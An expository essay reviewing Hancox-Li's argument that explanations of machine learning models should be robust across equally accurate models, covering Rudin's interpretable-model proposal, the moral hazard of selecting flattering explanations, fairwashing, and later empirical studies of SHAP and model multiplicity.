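Rudin, who co-wrote the papers behind both summaries, sees the abundance of good models as an advantage. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that a surrogate can closely imitate a black box while using completely different features, so its explanations may be false. She says organisations should instead make important decisions with models that people can understand directly.

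She thinks they can usually do so without losing accuracy because of the Rashomon Effect. If the data allow a large and varied set of good models, the set probably contains at least one simple model. This is a hypothesis, which she supports with examples. In a 2018 competition to predict credit default, interpretable models did as well as black boxes. In Broward County, three rules based on age, sex and the number of past offences predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If many equally accurate decision trees exist, an expert can pick the most understandable one or add further requirements.

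Hancox-Li accepts that the explanation would then be accurate about the model. But the rejected applicant would still not know that many equally good models would probably have led to the same decision for different reasons. This matters because applicants are likely to take the explanation as a justification, a point for which Hancox-Li cites Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues. They would then take "Your card balance was too high" to mean that high balances make people bad risks. If the bank could have given a hundred other explanations and mentions none, it withholds something the applicant would want to know, which Hancox-Li calls "a form of miseducation".

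The objection depends on the audience. Experienced data scientists know that a team discards many good models before choosing one, and Hancox-Li concedes that they might find a full account of this process excessive. For them, an explanation of the chosen model may be enough.

Much of the dispute arises because the two sides are explaining different things. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean an account of how a model works, as opposed to how the world works. For this, an interpretable model is clearly better than a black box with a surrogate. Her proposal gives applicants a true account of the bank's program, but they could still take it as a claim about borrowers. To prevent that, the bank would have to tell them that other good models have different explanations.

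Hancox-Li may understate the problem by assuming that the other models would have made the same decision. Equally accurate models can make mistakes on different people. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, cite estimates that good linear models disagree on 44% of the cases in COMPAS data, and good decision trees on 69%. An applicant whom another equally good model would have approved has a stronger complaint than one who was given only one of several possible explanations.

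### The moral hazard

Hancox-Li's ethical argument is about what organisations will do with this freedom. One can set it out as follows:

1. Several models predict about equally well, so accuracy does not decide between them.
2. These models have different explanations.
3. Customers or regulators find some of the explanations more acceptable than others.
4. The organisation knows this and benefits from giving an acceptable explanation.
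5. Expert knowledge does not narrow the choice to a single model.
6. The people who receive the explanation do not see the alternatives.

The organisation therefore has a motive and an opportunity to choose the model that makes it look best, and it can do so without saying anything false about that model.

Rudin's confidence in experts challenges the fifth premise. Hancox-Li replies that when many inputs are causally entangled, experts are unlikely to know enough to say which of several models is closest to reality. This is plausible, though the paper gives no evidence for it. Experts may also choose the model that suits their employer.

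The second premise is weaker than it looks, because decision trees with different structures can give the same explanations. Hancox-Li notes that equally accurate trees often have very different structures, and says that a significant difference in structure corresponds to a significant difference in explanation. But suppose a bank lends only to people with a card balance below 5,000 dollars and an income above 30,000. One tree checks the balance first and another checks the income first, but they reject exactly the same people. Any explanation that depends only on inputs and outputs, such as a counterfactual one, is the same for both. Dong and Rudin accordingly treat such trees as equivalent. The explanations differ only if the bank takes them from the applicant's path through the tree. It would then tell an applicant who fails both tests that the reason was the balance if it used the first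 tree, and income if it used the second.

The copied columns are a harder case. The models with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) would make different predictions for someone whose two recorded balances differed, but no such person exists. Shuffling one column creates records of such people, so the importance scores differ. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, argue that explanations should not depend on how a model behaves on unrealistic inputs. They also want explanations to differ whenever two models reach similar predictions by different mechanisms, because this helps people choose between the models. These demands conflict here, since the models use different columns but make the same prediction for every real applicant. The moral hazard argument requires only that some good models have different explanations,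 and the Broward County results support that.

It also matters whether the organisation is choosing among models or among explanations of one model. A court that switches to an equally accurate model that doesn't use race has changed how it makes decisions, possibly for the better. Dong and Rudin recommend switching to such a model where a good one exists, even if it is slightly less accurate. But people may conclude too much from the switch. If the police and courts are more likely to give black offenders a criminal record, a model that uses the record and ignores race will still carry information about race. Hancox-Li thinks a data scientist would realise this and most other people would not.

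An organisation can choose among many explanations of one model without changing the model's decisions. Rawal and colleagues show how four methods explain a neural network's prediction that a patient has diabetes. According to LIME, the patient's body mass index counted towards the diagnosis, but according to SHAP it counted against it.

### What people make of the explanations

Two studies from 2019 suggest that choosing a flattering explanation is feasible and that it works. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed that simple, fair-looking models can closely imitate an unfair one. On census data, a black box predicted high incomes for men more often than for women, by 13 percentage points. The best substitute agreed with 91% of its predictions but had a gap of less than 6 points. On data about reoffending, a substitute reduced a racial gap from 17 points to 8 but agreed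 with only 75% of the predictions, so an auditor who could compare the two models would have grounds for suspicion. An individual who sees only one decision could not make this comparison. For every woman in the census test whom the black box had classed as a low earner, the researchers found a substitute that gave the same result and showed no gap among people similar to her.

Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani studied how people react to such explanations. Hancox-Li reports that their participants considered race and gender inappropriate reasons for a bail decision. The participants found explanations that left these out much more acceptable than those that cited them, although all the explanations described the same black box and matched its predictions about equally well.

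One possible solution is to show people several explanations. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a tool that does this, and users largely distrusted it. Hancox-Li takes this as a sign that the approach may do little for trust. But if the explanations really conflict, distrust may be the right reaction, and an organisation should not hide the conflict just to avoid distrust.

Meyer and colleagues found something different in their survey. They described an AI system to 358 American adults, for uses ranging from tumour detection to airline upgrades, and asked how fair it was. They then told them that a second model did equally well but disagreed with the first in some cases, and asked again. On average, the ratings did not change significantly. But when the models disagreed, participants preferred to let a human expert decide, choosing this in about 80% of the comparisons that offered it. They disliked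 both picking at random and keeping the first model's answer.

This survey was about conflicting predictions, and the participants saw no explanations. Nobody told them that their own result depended on the choice of model, and hearing this would probably have made them less tolerant. The survey therefore doesn't show whether applicants would feel misled in the way Hancox-Li describes. It suggests that people can accept that several good models exist and still object to an organisation that ignores this.

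Hancox-Li ends the ethical argument by demanding accountability for how a model is developed, as well as for the finished model and its data. A bank would have to explain how it chose and combined its inputs, and why it rejected other models that were just as accurate. Without that information, applicants have little reason to trust even a correct explanation of the model it kept. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that disclosing the chosen model does not show how the developer chose it, and they recommend registering the plan for the model search in advance.

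## How later research has used and tested the argument

Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, counted 55 works citing *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* in a record indexed in January 2026. The count doesn't separate works that use the argument from works that only mention it. Two citing papers from 2022 each contain one sentence about Hancox-Li's paper, though both include other material relevant to its argument.

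Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, cites Hancox-Li's paper for the point that selecting models by how pleasing their explanations are creates a moral hazard. Galinkin wants similar cases to get similar explanations because people expect it, and does not discuss whether robustness is a sign of real patterns.

Galinkin's comparison of methods raises a problem for treating agreement across methods as evidence, because a second method adds no evidence if it is bound to agree with the first. The version of SHAP that works on any model uses LIME's procedure of fitting a linear model. Galinkin also reports a proof about SmoothGrad, which averages maps of the important pixels over several noisy copies of a picture. The proof shows that SmoothGrad gives the same explanation on average as a variant of LIME, provided both draw their noise from the same normal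 distribution.

### Do good models give an applicant the same reasons?

The other citing paper is Brunet, Anderson and Zemel's *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (2022). They mention Hancox-Li only as having explored the problem philosophically, but their experiments test one of the argument's main premises, that good models have different explanations. Hancox-Li's evidence for this came from feature importance over a whole dataset. Brunet and colleagues measured how much explanations of individual decisions vary, such as the explanation a rejected applicant gets.

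They used three public datasets, on missed credit card payments, serious delinquency and car insurance claims. For each dataset, they trained 1,224 models (logistic regressions and two kinds of neural network) and kept the best 36. They also trained the best design 100 times, changing only the random numbers used during training. They then calculated SHAP scores for 1,000 people and compared the models in pairs.

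The table shows how often two models' explanations for the same person differed in their top three features, and how often they contradicted each other. Two explanations differ if they have different top three features or give any of those features a different direction, regardless of order. They contradict each other if a top-three feature raises the risk in one explanation and lowers it in the other.

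| Predicted outcome | Top three differ, 36 best models | Top three differ, 100 copies | Contradiction, 36 best models | Contradiction, 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed card payment | 79.4% | 51.1% | 36.5% | 2.3% |
| Serious delinquency | 59.9% | 35.6% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Insurance claim | 76.6% | 43.4% | 13.0% | 0.2% |

The models agreed much more about whom to accept. With the threshold set to accept half of the applicants, two models made different decisions for 4% to 13% of them. So in these datasets, Hancox-Li was mostly right to assume that another good model would have made the same decision for different reasons.

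The figures for the top three features somewhat overstate the problem, because explanations count as different even when two features with nearly equal scores just swap third and fourth place. Contradictory explanations would trouble an applicant more, but they are rare between models of the same design. A bank looking for a flattering explanation would therefore probably gain more from trying other designs than from retraining the same one.

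Brunet and colleagues also worked out when contradictions can arise in linear models. In these models, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times its value, so the score's direction changes only if the weight changes sign. Suppose all inputs have a variance of 1, the best weight for late bills is 0.15, and a model counts as good if its squared error is within 0.01 of the lowest. If late bills are unrelated to the other inputs, the weight can differ from the best one by at most √0.01 = 0.1, so it lies between 0.05 and 0.25 and is always positive. If late bills have a correlation of 0.8 with card balance, the weight can differ by up to √(0.01 / (1 − 0.8²)), or about 0.167. Some good models will then have a slightly negative weight and count late bills in the applicant's favour.

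A bank can't avoid the problem by explaining only clear-cut decisions. For card payments and insurance claims, Brunet and colleagues found almost no relation between how closely the models' predictions of a person's risk matched and how closely their explanations matched. For delinquency, the relation was weak to moderate.

Some of the variation may come from the explanation method. Brunet and colleagues gave SHAP the same random samples for every model, so two models that behaved identically would have received identical scores. But Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that explanation methods must be tuned separately for each trained model to give stable results, even when the models have the same design. So settings that suit one model may produce an unreliable explanation of another.

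### Similar conclusions without the paper

Some of the main later work on model multiplicity does not cite Hancox-Li. In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) independently reach several of the same conclusions. They describe two credit-scoring models that make the same prediction for everyone, although one model's decisions are explained by gender and the other's by income and tax payments. A developer could exploit this by searching for a model that looks acceptable but still produces a discriminatory result.

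They also connect the problem to American law. Two federal statutes require lenders to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. The statutes do not require a lender to justify how it makes decisions unless its practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. A lender can apparently comply by giving the reasons from one model and not mentioning the others. If applicants take these reasons as a justification, as Hancox-Li expects, they are reading more into the notice than the law requires it to provide.

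Black and colleagues want developers to write down and defend the criteria a model must meet besides accuracy, and to say how they will choose among the models that meet them. One option is to let many models vote on each case. Earlier work they cite found that voting also makes explanations more stable. But two banks that each combine a hundred similar models may give an applicant the same explanation even if the models in each hundred disagree, so this stability isn't the convergence Hancox-Li asks for.

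For their review, *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) searched for terms such as "rashomon" and "model multiplicity". They found 339 papers and kept the 80 that dealt with the subject in depth. They do not cite Hancox-Li's paper, although its abstract uses the term "Rashomon Effect". They discuss the moral hazard as "hacking metrics", which covers searching among good models for one that satisfies a regulator's test without respecting the principle behind it.

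The review also helps to determine when good models are independent, a question that Hancox-Li left open. Ganesh and colleagues distinguish between choices that developers make deliberately, by convention, and arbitrarily. A developer who adopts a popular type of model without checking whether it suits the task is following convention. If many developers do this, their models will behave alike, and agreement between two banks' models may reflect only the shared convention. The 100 copies in the experiment by Brunet and colleagues are an extreme case. They agreed more often than the 36 varied models did, but their agreement is weaker evidence of a real pattern because they shared everything except their random numbers.

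### Hancox-Li's second paper

In *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021) argued against universal standards for judging feature importance. They did not cite the 2020 robustness paper, so readers have to work out how the two fit together.

Hancox-Li and Kumar start from feminist epistemology, which holds that everyone's knowledge depends partly on their social position, and that people with little power may notice things others miss. It still allows that some accounts can be less false than others, so it is not complete relativism.

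Hancox-Li and Kumar criticise deriving a method from supposedly desirable axioms. SHAP's developers stress that only Shapley values satisfy certain conditions, but this matters only if one insists on every condition, and even in game theory some mathematicians regarded some of them as merely convenient. Hancox-Li and Kumar also object to ranking all methods on one benchmark, because a single ranking would hide differences in how well a method serves different purposes. In one user study, SHAP was not much help to data scientists looking for obvious problems in their data, while in another it was good at producing explanations that matched human intuition.

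They also trace how the meaning of importance changed. Statisticians used to measure it to drop unneeded inputs and get a simpler model, which was more likely to describe a real phenomenon. Breiman proposed instead that a variable is important if deleting it seriously harms prediction, and he imitated deletion by shuffling the variable's values. The main example in the 2020 paper, the good models of reoffending in Broward County, relies on this kind of measure. Even if all those models agreed on the importance scores, that would show only how much accurate prediction depends on criminal history, not what leads people to reoffend.

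Both of Hancox-Li's papers make the standards for an explanation depend on its purpose, but they treat disagreement between explanations differently. The 2020 paper treats it as a reason to doubt that any one explanation reflects a real pattern, while the 2021 paper more readily treats it as a difference of perspective. The 2021 paper also discusses whether scores should be true to the model or true to the data, and recommends showing people several explanations.

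The two positions are compatible if one distinguishes explanations that address the same question from those that address different ones. One version of SHAP explains the program and the other explains the data, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. But if one model indicates that card balance is the best sign of default among the bank's borrowers and another indicates that late bills are, the conflict is a reason for doubt, because both address the same question. Showing the applicant both explanations is honest, but it doesn't make both correct. The practical advice is nearly the same, since the 2020 paper also recommends summarising the different explanations.

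The second paper also points to a weakness in the first. Suppose every good model of a bank's records treats a long stay in one job as a sign of reliability. Seasonal workers may know that people like them repay just as regularly, out of savings that the bank never recorded. None of the models has data on those savings, so they can't differ over how much the savings matter. Their agreement would be better evidence if people with different knowledge had helped choose the inputs, and the 2020 paper does not consider this kind of independence.

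### Does agreement between models track the truth?

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, tested something close to Hancox-Li's central claim. They were concerned about business researchers who train a model, explain it with SHAP or LIME, and present the result as a fact about customers. They reviewed 181 papers that used these methods, 56 of them from leading journals. About 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data. One took SHAP scores to show which smartphone features customers prefer.

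To find out whether this is justified, Wang and colleagues simulated datasets in which they knew the true relationships, and varied how complicated these were. They then checked whether the explanations correctly showed which features raise the outcome and which lower it, and whether they ranked the features correctly by strength. For example, if each extra unit of card balance adds three points to the true risk and each late bill adds one, an explanation that shows both raising the risk but ranks late bills as stronger gets the directions right and the ranking wrong.

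The explanations often looked accurate on average, but their quality varied widely. They were reliable only when the model predicted well, and some were far off even then. In these simulations, correlation between features was the main cause of error, and other kinds of complexity made little practical difference. This partly corrects Hancox-Li's suspicion that good models can imitate one another because features interact in complicated ways.

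Wang and colleagues then compared equally accurate models. When the models' explanations agreed, the explanations were also more likely to match the true relationships, especially in how they ranked features. Agreement between the models' predictions was less informative. The result is good evidence for Hancox-Li's view that convergence across models can indicate a real pattern, and it gives researchers a check they can run without knowing the true relationships.

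The check indicates only how far to trust explanations for a dataset as a whole, and an individual applicant would want to know more than that. Also, the true relationships generate the data in a simulation, while a bank's records can have faults that every model shares. Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers should use these explanations to propose hypotheses and then test those hypotheses with more rigorous methods. Hancox-Li recommends much the same use in science.

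### Faithfulness to a model and truth about the world

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) raise a related concern about research on the inner workings of neural networks. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, they argue that this research could reveal faults that ordinary performance tests miss, but only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A reproducible method finds the same mechanism in repeated runs and when the inputs change somewhat. Lee and colleagues think such robustness may eventually lead to faithful explanations, which correctly describe how the model works. Faithfulness is hard to measure directly because, as Spieker and colleagues note, tests for it typically need known correct answers or artificial data, or examine only one model.

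Lee and colleagues give the example of a program that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and uses the masculine form for the doctor. Suppose one neuron determines that form, and in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. Sentences about female doctors or male nurses would then be needed to test whether the neuron detects doctors or men. If it responds to men in any job, its activity isn't evidence that the program infers gender from profession.

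This kind of robustness across inputs requires a claim about the model to remain true for new inputs, whereas Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured whether similar inputs have similar explanations. Even a decision tree whose explanations change abruptly at a threshold can support a claim that remains true for new inputs.

Current methods often fall short. Sparse autoencoders, for example, describe a language model's internal activity with a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In one case, researchers found a feature connected with refusing requests when they used chat-formatted text, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text. There is some evidence that autoencoders trained on different models find similar broad concepts, while the finer ones depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. With the duplicated columns of card balances, too, only the coarse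 explanation was robust.

Hancox-Li's thesis that robustness matters only to someone interested in real patterns in the world therefore needs a qualification. Someone who cares only about one model also needs explanations that hold up across inputs and repeated runs. The thesis still seems right about robustness across models, which such a person does not need.

Even an explanation that is faithful to every good model can be wrong about the world. Lee and colleagues discuss datasets used to train models to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In popular datasets, models could often give the right answer after seeing only one of the two sentences. Suppose this was because the people who wrote the contradictory sentences used "not" unusually often. Every good model might then rely on "not", and a faithful explanation of each would cite that word. The explanations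 would match and would describe a real pattern in the dataset, but they would be wrong about contradiction, which depends on what both sentences mean.
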